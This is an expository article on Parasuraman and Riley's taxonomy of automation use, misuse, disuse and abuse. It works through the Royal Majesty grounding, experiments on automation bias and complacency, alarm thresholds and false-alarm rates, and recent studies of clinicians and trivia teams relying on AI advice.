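# Use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation: Parasuraman and Riley's taxonomy

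## The four terms and how to sort a case

In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, the terms use, misuse, disuse and abuse describe the ways people handle automation, well or badly. Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist at the Catholic University of America, and Victor Riley, an engineer at the Honeywell Technology Center, set them out in *Humans and Automation* (1997), a review of theoretical, experimental and analytical studies.

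Most writing on automation at that time dealt with technical questions, such as how to build a function and which sensors, controls and software it needed. Parasuraman and Riley found this unsurprising, given the ingenuity of systems such as automatic landing, and noted that the economic benefits also drew public attention to the technical side. Writers had no comparable vocabulary for the role of the person working with the machine. "Human error" covers both the pilot who leaves everything to the autopilot and the pilot who refuses to use it, although the two need opposite remedies. The term also implies that whoever was at the controls was at fault.

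Parasuraman and Riley define automation as a machine, usually a computer, carrying out a function that a person used to carry out. The US Federal Aviation Administration cites them for a nearly identical definition in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard. The definition doesn't depend on how clever the machine is. An alarm clock, a spam filter and a system that reads medical scans all qualify, even if they take over only part of a job.

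Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. The term is neutral, while misuse, disuse and abuse are departures from good use. Misuse is over-reliance on automation when the operator should have checked it or acted without it. It appears as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or switching off automation that would have helped, commonly because it has given too many false alarms. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give the example of paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the possible benefit.

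Designers and managers, rather than operators, commit abuse. Designers do so when they automate a function without due regard for the effects on human performance, and managers when they introduce the automation with the same disregard. The operator's job then tends to become a by-product, made up of whatever tasks the machine leaves over. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote misuse and disuse, so an operator's failure may stem from a design decision made years earlier.

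Neither "misuse" nor "abuse" implies bad intent in this taxonomy, although in AI policy "misuse" usually means using a system to do harm, and in ordinary speech "abuse" suggests much the same. A conscientious officer can misuse an autopilot by relying on it too much, and a well-meaning manager can abuse automation by buying it without considering how it will affect the people who operate it.

Some later writers leave abuse out of the taxonomy. Bender (2025), writing about pilots, summarizes it as use, misuse and disuse, and Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, cite the 1997 paper for under-use and over-reliance. These terms are enough for a study of operators' choices, but omitting abuse is a serious loss in an investigation because misuse and disuse both describe the operator.

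### Why people switch automation on

Riley (1995), in *Issues Associated with Operator Use of Automation*, warned people who design and certify flight decks that pilots may rely on automation too much or too little, and focused on how pilots decide whether to use it. The 1997 review names trust, mental workload and risk as influences on that decision. Self-confidence also influences it, as does cognitive overhead, the mental effort of working out whether the aid is worth engaging.

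In this literature, trust is an attitude, the expectation that the machine will help when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. Use is a behaviour, and on average trust predicts it only weakly. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), a dissertation at Colorado State University, collected the published correlations between people's stated trust and their actual dependence on automation. They ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, with a weighted mean of about 0.15, which would mean that trust explains about 2% of the variation in behaviour.

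Trust predicts automation use better when it is compared with self-confidence. Patton reports that Riley's experiments and John Lee and Neville Moray's 1992 experiments both found that people tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task by hand, and tend to leave it off when their confidence is greater. Riley also found that self-confidence was a poor measure of competence. People's accuracy at the manual task did not correlate with how much they used the automation, so the operators who most need help may not be the ones who use it.

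The findings on workload are less consistent. When automation is always present, people generally depend on it more as the task gets harder. But neither Riley nor Lee and Moray found that difficulty affected whether people chose to switch it on. Patton suspected that weak methods explained the null results, because Riley had varied many things at once and another study that found no effect had only ten participants.

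Patton ran a larger test, with 155 undergraduates managing a simulated warehouse. Packages filled a truck on one side of the screen, and the participant had three seconds to dispatch it once it was full. On the other side, the participant matched package codes whose letters looked either alike or different. An optional aid flashed "DISPATCH" over the truck. It erred on two trials in 15, once by failing to flash and once by flashing too early. After trying each version with and without the aid, participants chose whether to have it for the next block.

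The harder codes reduced matching accuracy from 93% to 81% and also worsened truck dispatching. But 60% of participants chose the aid in one condition and 55% in the other, a difference well within chance. This may be because their self-confidence had not fallen significantly either. Participants who never chose the aid had much more confidence in themselves than trust in the machine. This gap was smaller among those who chose it once, and smaller still among those who chose it twice.

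This supports the older finding, but the cause is uncertain. Patton asked about trust and self-confidence after the choice to avoid influencing it, and people who have just done the job by hand may report more confidence for that reason. In two further experiments, in which participants had to pick out hostile ships, workload did affect use. Use differed between the easiest and hardest of four levels, and in the last experiment it varied with how heavy participants felt the workload to be. Use seems to depend on the difficulty that the operator notices.

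The effect of risk is harder to isolate. Part of it probably comes through trust, since reviewers of the trust literature list a task's risks and benefits among the factors that raise or lower trust. The evidence on the effort of deciding is more direct. People who can choose among several levels of automation tend to pick one and stay with it, and in one study that Patton cites, participants with seven hours of training changed levels more often than newcomers did. An operator who never changes the setting may have found the decision too much effort.

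None of these factors allows a confident prediction of whether a particular person will use automation. Parasuraman and Riley attributed this to interactions between the factors and large differences between individuals, and later work has not removed either obstacle. Some people who trust themselves more than the machine still use it part of the time. The order of learning also has an effect. Contrary to Patton's expectation, participants who first did the warehouse task by hand chose the aid more often than those who began with it. A record of when operators switch a system on, overrule it or ignore it is more useful for judging how it is working in practice than a survey of whether they trust it.

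### Three questions, in order

The definitions yield a short procedure for sorting a case.

1. Could the automation have helped? Compare the system, in the condition it was in at that moment, with what the operator could have done without it. Someone who switches off a tool that does the job worse than a person has made good use of the switch, and there is no disuse to explain.
2. Did the operator depend on it too much or too little? Judge this by what the operator could have known at the time and by the checks within reach. The outcome does not settle it. A person who makes a reasonable check, follows a reliable aid and is unlucky has misused nothing.
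3. Did the design or a management rule make that conduct likely? This needs an answer whatever the second question produced, because abuse and operator failure can occur together.

The order of the questions matters because blaming bad design is only a guess until the investigator knows what the operator did and what the machine could do. But an investigator who stops at the second question will nearly always blame the operator.

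### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On the evening of June 10, 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. The weather was clear and the sea calm. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, reconstructed the voyage in detail in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

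Within about an hour of departure on June 9, the GPS receiver's antenna cable came apart at its connector. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and compass heading. The estimate did not account for wind and current, which were pushing the ship west-southwest, but the autopilot kept steering by it. Lee and See write that the ship drifted for 24 hours. The NTSB reports that more than 34 hours passed before anyone noticed, which is about the time since the ship left the pier. Counted from the first loss of signal, it was about 33.5 hours.

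Could the automation have helped? It had done so very well for three and a half years, but once the cable parted, the GPS could no longer do what the officers relied on it for. The ship also carried a second receiver, Loran-C, which used radio stations on land. When the master had it checked after the grounding, it showed the ship's actual position.

The officers depended on the GPS too much, although they had the means to detect its error. Its small display showed the codes "SOL" and "DR", meaning no satellite solution and dead reckoning. All the watch officers understood these codes, but all testified that they had not seen them. They plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took it from the GPS, so the plot repeated the receiver's error. The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS with Loran-C twice on the last afternoon. The second officer, who had the final watch, said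 that it was not his practice to make such comparisons, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

The watch officers also missed or ignored other evidence. The chief officer took a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes without confirming it by eye; it was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, in part because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported red lights where there should have been none, and later blue and white water dead ahead, the second officer took no action. This is misuse, and the NTSB used a similar term in its statement of probable cause, which begins with the watch officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge system. The second officer's false report to the master was a breach of duty, and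 only the reason he gave for it belongs under misuse.

Asking the third question uncovers at least as much. When the receiver lost its satellites, it chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm. It had a switch for a louder external alarm, but nobody had connected one. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to read that mark because they did not expect a device that identified itself as GPS to send anything except satellite-based positions.

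The one remaining loud alarm could not detect the drift. The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded the alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. After the GPS fell back to dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed data, so they agreed almost perfectly while the ship drifted. Earlier GPS trouble had usually set off the alarm, so the crew had learned to take silence as a sign that the position was good. The NTSB describes this as an inversion, in which people come to treat a backup warning as the primary source and stop looking at the instrument.

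Management also contributed. Majesty Cruise Line had configured the receiver to fall back automatically. The company required officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes but did not say how, and did not require them to compare GPS with Loran-C. The second officer had trained on the job for three weeks but had taken no classroom or simulator course on the bridge system, although the manufacturer sold one. The manufacturer had warned in its manual that a navigator overseeing a faultless system might lose interest. These circumstances fit the definition of abuse, although the NTSB does not use the term, because designers and managers had left the officers to monitor the system and had given little thought to whether people could do that. The loose cable was an ordinary equipment fault and falls outside the taxonomy.

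So the case fits two labels, and arguably a third. The officers normally set the ship's depth alarm to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but on this voyage nobody had changed it from the harbour setting of zero. The NTSB thought the correct setting might have given up to 40 minutes' warning. Leaving a useful alarm at a setting where it cannot sound is neglect of automation, which is disuse, and it happened on the same night as the over-reliance.

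Who has to act depends on the label. To address the misuse, the NTSB asked the cruise line to make its officers use landmarks, soundings and more than one source of position. Better watchkeeping would not have fixed the unconnected external alarm or the autopilot's inability to recognise invalid data. Two months after the grounding, the board had already urged the autopilot's manufacturer, the marine electronics association and several shipping bodies to warn operators and have them check their own bridge systems for similar faults.

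## Testing for misuse: do people catch the machine's errors?

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* missed one failure on one voyage, and a shipping company can't work out from that how often its other officers would miss the same thing. To measure that rate before an accident, someone has to create failures on purpose and count how many of them people catch. Psychologists have run such tests on pilots, students and doctors since the early 1990s, and their methods have five main steps.

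1. Measure how well people do the task without the aid, on the same cases. Otherwise ordinary human error will count as misuse.
2. Plant known errors of both kinds. In some cases the aid stays silent about a real problem, and in others it gives wrong advice. The evidence that would expose the error must be within the operator's reach.
3. Keep the normal workload, including the tasks that have nothing to do with the aid.
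4. Compute two rates. The omission rate is the number of unannounced problems people missed, divided by the number planted. The commission rate is the number of times they followed wrong advice, divided by the number of times they received it. From each, subtract the share of those same cases that people get wrong unaided.
5. Record what people looked at before they decided.

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026), a medical review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. An evaluator can then count how often clinicians changed a correct decision to an incorrect one, as well as how often they corrected a mistake.

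### The experiments behind the test

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, showed that workload affects whether people catch automation's errors. Their participants flew a simulation in which they tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. Occasionally the automation failed to deal with a fault. Participants caught far fewer of these failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. But people who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of them, so the faults were easy enough to see.

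The best-known evidence from professionals comes from *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), a flight-simulator study of airline pilots used to computerised cockpits. Some automated functions failed without notice, and at one point the system gave a false warning of an engine fire although the other engine indications were normal. Every pilot shut the engine down. When describing their decisions afterwards, pilots were likely to "remember" confirming cues that had not been there. An evaluator who relies on interviews may therefore hear about checks that never took place.

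That study had no unaided group. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, included one in an experiment with 80 students, which she, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives the details. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button at points on a map and responded when gauges went into the red. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on six more. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

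In mammography, the errors come from software that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making*, followed up a British trial of such software to examine what happens when its output is wrong. The most important cases were cancers the software had not marked.

| Study | What people had to catch | With the aid | Comparison |
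|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) | Failures of automated gauge monitoring | Caught 33% at constant reliability | Caught 82% at varying reliability; nearly all when monitoring was the only task |
| Mosier and colleagues (1998) | Unannounced failures | Missed 55% | No unaided group |
| Mosier and colleagues (1998) | One false fire warning | 100% of pilots followed it | No unaided group |
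| Skitka and colleagues (1999) | Six unannounced events per student | Missed 41% | Missed 3% without the aid |
| Skitka and colleagues (1999) | Six wrong directives per student | Followed 65% | Not possible without an aid |
| Alberdi and colleagues (2004) | Cancers left unmarked by the software | Found 21% | Found 46% without the software |

These percentages cover only the cases in which the machine failed, which are rare with a good machine, and not all decisions. In Skitka's experiment the aided students did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the unaided students. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer right on the 12 where it didn't. At those rates, the aid would have stopped improving the overall score once it failed on roughly one event in five. That figure is rough because Skitka counted any response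 to an unannounced event as a catch, and so scored those events more leniently than the rest.

A high rate of omission or commission errors shows that the person is a weak safeguard against the aid's failures, but it is not a reason to remove the aid. The weakness matters a great deal if the safety case depends on that person.

### Why people miss what is in front of them

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, a psychologist in Berlin, brought these findings together in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Researchers had mostly studied complacency in people monitoring a process and automation bias in people taking advice. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that both depend on attention. An operator with several things to do shifts attention from the task the machine handles well to the tasks that must be done by hand. The longer the operator goes without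 checking the machine and nothing goes wrong, the less necessary checking seems.

This explains why the effect nearly vanished when monitoring was the only task. It also fits Skitka's odd finding that students thought the aid had announced only about 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. They underrated the aid and still missed events it failed to announce, so exaggerated faith in the machine cannot be the whole explanation.

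People can look at the right information and still miss an error. In simulated process-control tasks, Manzey and colleagues found that some people accepted a false diagnosis even though they had called up all the readings needed to refute it. Parasuraman and Manzey compare this to looking without seeing, in which someone looks directly at an object but doesn't take it in. A log of the screens an operator opened can therefore reveal a missing check, but not whether the operator checked the readings properly.

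In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the whole way researchers measured complacency. They argued that a missed failure doesn't show that an operator checked the machine too seldom, because checking takes time from other work and a reliable machine needs little of it. In their view, researchers can't call an operator complacent without first working out how often an ideal monitor would have checked.

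A simple model shows how someone can check a machine at the best interval and still miss most brief failures. Suppose each check loses *c* units of work, failures arrive at a rate of λ per minute, and each minute of undetected failure loses *d* units. Someone who checks every *T* minutes loses *c*/*T* units per minute to checking. A failure goes unseen for *T*/2 minutes on average, which adds about λ*dT*/2. The total is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/(λ*d*)), so the best interval doubles if the machine fails a quarter as often. In Skitka's simulation, gauges stayed in the red for 10 seconds. A person who looks every 40 seconds will miss three in four such events, even if 40 seconds is the best interval.

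In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) measured how thoroughly people check an automated aid's diagnoses. They had 24 participants run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers determined in advance which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis, then recorded which ones participants called up. Participants generally checked less than the standard required. Those who followed a false diagnosis had checked especially little, although others who also checked too little did not follow it.

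This settles part of the dispute by providing a measure of complacency that doesn't depend on whether anything went wrong. But the measure's standard is complete verification, and Moray and Inagaki could fairly say that complete verification is not always worth the effort. Skitka's results are harder for them to explain. If the aided students had watched the gauges less because they sensibly moved their effort elsewhere, their tracking should have improved, but it did not differ significantly from the unaided group's. They also reported working just as hard, so Skitka measured no benefit from the reduced monitoring.

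In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticized complacency as a folk model, a familiar word that relabels a problem without explaining it. An investigator finds that the crew missed something, says they were complacent, and cites the miss as proof. No observation could contradict such an explanation. This criticism is fair for many accident reports, but it has less force against experiments that count checks or track eye movements. In those experiments, researchers can measure complacency separately from errors, and they have found each without the other.

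The term "over-reliance" can still mislead people about the remedy. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that it may reflect misunderstandings of the causes, and that the usual responses, training and changes of procedure, don't address all of those causes. Saying only that an operator relied too much gives a manager almost nothing to change, so a finding of misuse should state which evidence the operator failed to look at, or looked at and discounted.

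### What reduces the errors

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some participants to wrong diagnoses from the aid during training and only told the others that it could be wrong. The participants who had experienced the errors later checked the aid's diagnoses more than the others did. They still did not check as fully as they should have, and the training did not prevent all commission errors.

Skitka tested several simpler measures on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some were told that they *could* verify the aid's directives, some that they *must*, and some were taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive. The order to verify and the on-screen prompt made no detectable difference. Teaching students about the errors reduced commexission errors from 3.8 out of 6 with the ordinary instructions to 2.6,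 but left omission errors unchanged. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in the published version. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that instruction cannot prevent automation bias. That is true if they mean eliminate it, but reducing commission errors by about a third is still useful.

The two kinds of error probably differ because a wrong directive gives the operator an occasion to check, while an omission doesn't, so the operator must keep looking for problems that haven't been reported.

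Pairs did no better than people working alone on either measure. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from someone whose only job is to monitor. But it is evidence against assuming that adding a second busy person will halve the error rate.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. When Mosier and colleagues told pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, the pilots' behaviour did not change significantly. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more inclined to feel accountable. In a later experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for overall performance or for accuracy. The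 instruction may have had less effect on professional pilots because they already answer for their decisions every working day.

### Doctors and a failing AI

The early studies used aids with fixed rules, and most gave people a clear instrument to check against. But a doctor checking an AI often has only their own uncertain judgement. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI that was breaking down. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were medical students in their final year. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI that, according to the instructions, had been 96% accurate in validation. Schlicker and colleagues edited the advice so that it was right in nine of the first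 ten cases, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Participants classified 81% of the heart sounds correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants ended up agreeing with a wrong AI 42% of the time. Some of those errors would have occurred without the AI, but the unaided baseline shows that not all of them would have. Half the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the advice, and the accuracy of these first answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks.

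That early answer was also the remedy under test, which designers call cognitive forcing. People who have committed to a view are supposed to use the AI's advice to revise it instead of starting from the advice. The remedy didn't help. In the last block, those who decided first were right 52% of the time after seeing the advice, against 65% for those who saw the advice at the start. With 24 people in each group and wide variation between them, this is weak evidence that deciding first does harm, but it doesn't support the claim that deciding first protects people.

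A likely reason is that the participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the system, although those answers were no worse. After the session, only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when Schlicker and colleagues asked directly about changes in the system. Divided attention does not easily explain the result, because the participants had no second task and could replay each recording as often as they liked. People may follow a wrong machine even when they are paying full attention, if the evidence is hard to read.

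The breakdown was steeper than most real ones would be. In the last block, the picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording than the audio, as an extra sign of malfunction. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of that mismatch from that of the bad advice. Both would probably make the failure easier to spot.

Seeing how patients fare may not correct the error either. In experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. Physicians gave those patients the treatment more often and judged it more effective for them, although the recoveries they saw did not differ between these patients and the rest. This also happened when the treatment worked for nobody.

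### What a 7% rate is a share of

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, report a much lower figure, an automation bias rate of 7%. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a certain DNA test. In 38 cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side when the AI's estimate was also on that side. The 7% is those 38 cases divided by all 560 aided estimates, including the many in which the AI was right and this error was impossible. The share of the AI's errors that experts accepted must therefore be higher than 7%.

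In another 29 cases, a correct AI led an expert to switch to the right side of the threshold. Harmful switches therefore outnumbered helpful ones, even though the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI. The AI may not have caused all 38 harmful switches. An expert who puts a borderline image at 24% one day may put it at 27% two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without the AI to show how often that happens.

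For half the images, the experts had only ten seconds. They made 19 harmful switches both with and without the time limit, but their answers in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it. An evaluator who counted only errors would have missed this difference. Rosbach and colleagues also estimated how much weight experts gave to the AI's figure and to their own. Without the limit, the weights were 0.41 for the AI's figure and 0.57 for their own; with it, they were 0.48 and 0.50. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

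Experience offered some protection in mammography too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists were right on 82% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right on 80% and 20%. Without an unaided reading for comparison, these figures can't separate the help from correct suggestions from the harm done by wrong ones.

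Dividing harmful changes by all readings, rather than by those in which the AI was wrong, can make misuse look rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 aided readings by eight pathologists, of which 12 changed from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one. That is 0.2%, about a thirtieth of the rate in the tumour-cell study, but the lung pathologists weren't necessarily thirty times as vigilant, because the rate also depends on how often the AI errs. If users accept half of an AI's errors, harmful changes make up 5% of all readings when the AI errs in 10% of cases, but only 0.5% when it errs in 1%.

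The lung study also shows why evaluators need an unaided reading for comparison. Pathologists ended up with the AI's wrong diagnosis in 93 readings, but in 81 of these they had already been wrong without it. An evaluator who had only the aided readings would have blamed the AI for all 93 errors, when it introduced only 12.

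## Preventing disuse: how to set an alarm that people heed

False alarms commonly cause disuse, the opposite of over-reliance. Parasuraman and Riley traced these false alarms to designers' decisions about how much evidence should trigger an alarm. Designers usually assume, as Wickens and Colcombe (2007) note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, that a missed hazard is worse than a false alarm, so they set the alarm to sound on little evidence. But hazards are rare, so almost every case the system examines is harmless, and even a small error rate on harmless cases produces more false alarms than there are hazards. Operators then respond slowly, ignore the alarm or disable it, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

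### Why most alarms are false

The share of alarms that are true depends on three numbers. The base rate *p* is how often the hazard occurs, the hit rate *H* is the share of hazards that set off the alarm, and the false alarm rate *F* is the share of harmless cases that set it off. Then:

share of alarms that are true = *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Suppose a system screens 100,000 cases, of which 100 are hazards.

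| Detector | Hazards missed | True alarms | All alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *H* = 99%, *F* = 5% | 1 | 99 | 5,094 | 1.9% |
| *H* = 90%, *F* = 1% | 10 | 90 | 1,089 | 8.3% |
| *H* = 99%, *F* = 0.1% | 1 | 99 | 199 | about 50% |

A designer can move from the first row to the second by setting a stricter threshold, but the alarm will then miss nine more events. Reaching the third row, where false alarms fall to a fiftieth and the hit rate stays the same, requires a better detector.

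Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings, because dangerous conditions are rare. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) reached the same conclusion about car collision warnings in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*.

If operators answer every alarm, the easily triggered detector in the first row catches more hazards than the one in the second. But if they skip some alarms and can't tell true ones from false, an operator who answers 80% of the first detector's alarms will catch about 79 hazards, while one who answers all of the second's will catch 90. The first detector loses its advantage once operators' response rate to it falls below about 91% of their response rate to the second.

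Few people can work out from a detector's hit rate how many of its alarms are true. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, give the example of an airport detector that is right 95% of the time, whether or not a bag contains a threat. If 1% of bags contain a threat, only 16% of its alarms are true. In their experiment, 60 participants steered simulated drones while an imperfect detector looked for people in the drones' photographs. Participants who knew how often the detector's alarms and silences were correct depended on it more appropriately, and scored higher, than those who knew how often it gave an alarm when someone was there and stayed silent when no one was. An operator of the first detector in the table should therefore be told that about one alarm in 50 is real, not that the system finds 99% of hazards.

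### How people answer a doubtful alarm

When operators cannot check whether alarms are true, the best policy is to answer all of them or none, depending on the consequences of a miss and a false alarm. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues in which 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms were true. Most participants roughly matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, and only about 10% took the all-or-none approach.

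When most alarms are true, people respond correctly more often by answering every alarm than by matching their response rate to the share that are true. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who answers all of them is correct 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random 75% is correct only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²) and ignores a quarter of the real hazards.

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants, who did a quality-control task alongside at least one other task. The share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90%. When participants couldn't check the alarms and half or fewer were true, most left a significant number unanswered. This effect was much smaller when they could compare an alarm with the underlying data, even if checking took more effort, though a heavier workload changed how they responded. A designer who can't improve the detector can still reduce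 disuse by showing the reading that triggered the alarm. Dzindolet and colleagues report that Bliss and colleagues also reduced the cry-wolf effect by telling people how trustworthy the alarm was.

The alarms in these experiments were right more often than those in many real systems. Even the worst alarm that Manzey and colleagues tested was right five times as often as the first detector in the table.

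### What false alarms and misses each damage

In papers from 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means taking no action while it is silent. Meyer's account implied that false alarms would weaken compliance and misses would weaken reliance. If false alarms weakened only compliance, an over-sensitive alarm would still leave operators free to do other work between alarms.

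Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who tracked a moving target with a joystick and reported when a hard-to-read gauge left its safe range. Some students had no alarm, some had a perfect one, some had one that gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, and the rest had one that missed 32 of the 40 real failures.

Misses appeared to damage only reliance, as Meyer's account implied, but false alarms damaged both reliance and compliance. Even while the alarm was silent, participants with the false-alarm-prone system tracked the target worse than those with the perfect alarm, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. They did not need to look, because this alarm never missed a failure, and they knew its only errors would be false alarms. They also detected failures less accurately than participants with no alarm.

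Wickens and Colcombe found a case in which extra false alarms were worth having. Student pilots performed a steering task while a traffic display warned of possible collisions. Two versions of the alert were each right 75% of the time, but one made equal numbers of misses and false alarms and the other made four false alarms for every miss. With more false alarms, the pilots complied less with the alert but steered better and judged conflicts more accurately.

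The two results are less contradictory than they look. About 72% of the alerts were true in the pilots' false-alarm-prone version, compared with 56% in the students' version, so the pilots had more reason to keep trusting theirs. Real problems occurred in about half of the cases in both experiments, so neither can show what happens to reliance when 98% of alarms are false.

### Alarms with more than two levels

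Parasuraman and Riley suggested "likelihood alarms", which show how probable the danger is and let a designer use two thresholds at once. If the first two rows of the table are two settings of one detector, the 1,089 cases above the stricter threshold could trigger a "warning", and 8.3% of these warnings would be true. The 4,005 cases between the two thresholds could trigger a "caution", and nine of these, or 0.2%, would be true. The operator could respond to warnings immediately and check cautions when less busy.

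The evidence for graded alarms is mixed. According to Wickens and Colcombe, Robert Sorkin and colleagues (1988) found that graded alarms improved people's responses to the alarm when their other task was difficult, but did not improve their performance on that task. In Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments, a three-level alert had no overall advantage over a two-level one. In the first experiment, it sped up pilots' responses when steering was easy and slowed them when steering was hard. The three-level alert was also somewhat worse at distinguishing conflicts from safe passes, which may partly explain why it did no better overall.

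Du and colleagues' literature review found that people generally trust and follow an alert more when its level indicates a higher likelihood. Designers intend this, but it doesn't guarantee better decisions. In a sonar study the review cites, rings showing how likely a target was did not seem to help people distinguish targets from noise. Graded alarms are worth trying, but designers should test them while operators are doing their other work.

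### When ignoring the aid is right

Ignoring an aid that makes performance worse is not disuse. In a 2007 synthesis of experiments, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated that a diagnostic aid stops helping when its reliability falls below about 70%. Wickens and Colcombe, citing that work, put the threshold at around 75% and add that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid when they would do better alone. The threshold has exceptions in both directions. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, both faulty alarms were 60% reliable, but only the one that gave false alarms made detection significantly worse than having no alarm.

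Reliability in this sense is the share of all cases that the machine classifies correctly, which makes it a poor guide when hazards are rare. If hazards occur in 0.1% of cases, an alarm that never sounded would be 99.9% reliable. The first detector in the table is 95% reliable, although 98% of its alarms are false.

A better guide is the harm of missing a hazard compared with that of responding unnecessarily. The first detector gives about 50 false alarms for each true one, so answering them all is worthwhile only if a missed hazard is more than about 50 times as bad as an unnecessary response. That is clearly true of a bomb in a suitcase but probably not of a misfiled invoice. If it isn't true, operators who ignore the alarm are using their time well, and whoever set the threshold should change it.

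In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed when people mute an AI. In two trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players formed teams with AI agents that could answer some questions on their own, at the risk of losing points. A team could mute an agent it no longer trusted. Gor and colleagues estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents than by leaving them on. But 73% of the muting decisions came later than the best moment, when the agent might already have lost the team points.

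### Under-use of AI advice

The tournaments also tested whether players took good advice. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw the answers of two AI agents and then chose a final one. Teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of opportunities, and abandoned their own correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. The first rate rose to 64.5% when one of the agents agreed with the team's wrong answer. Distrust of AI can't fully explain those cases, because one agent had given the same answer as the team. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models are better, so players who ignored a current one would probably lose more.

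Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments in which disuse was much stronger. Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs and saw an automated aid's answer only after giving their own. They then chose whether their own decisions or the aid's would determine their reward. Even among students who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81% chose their own decisions.

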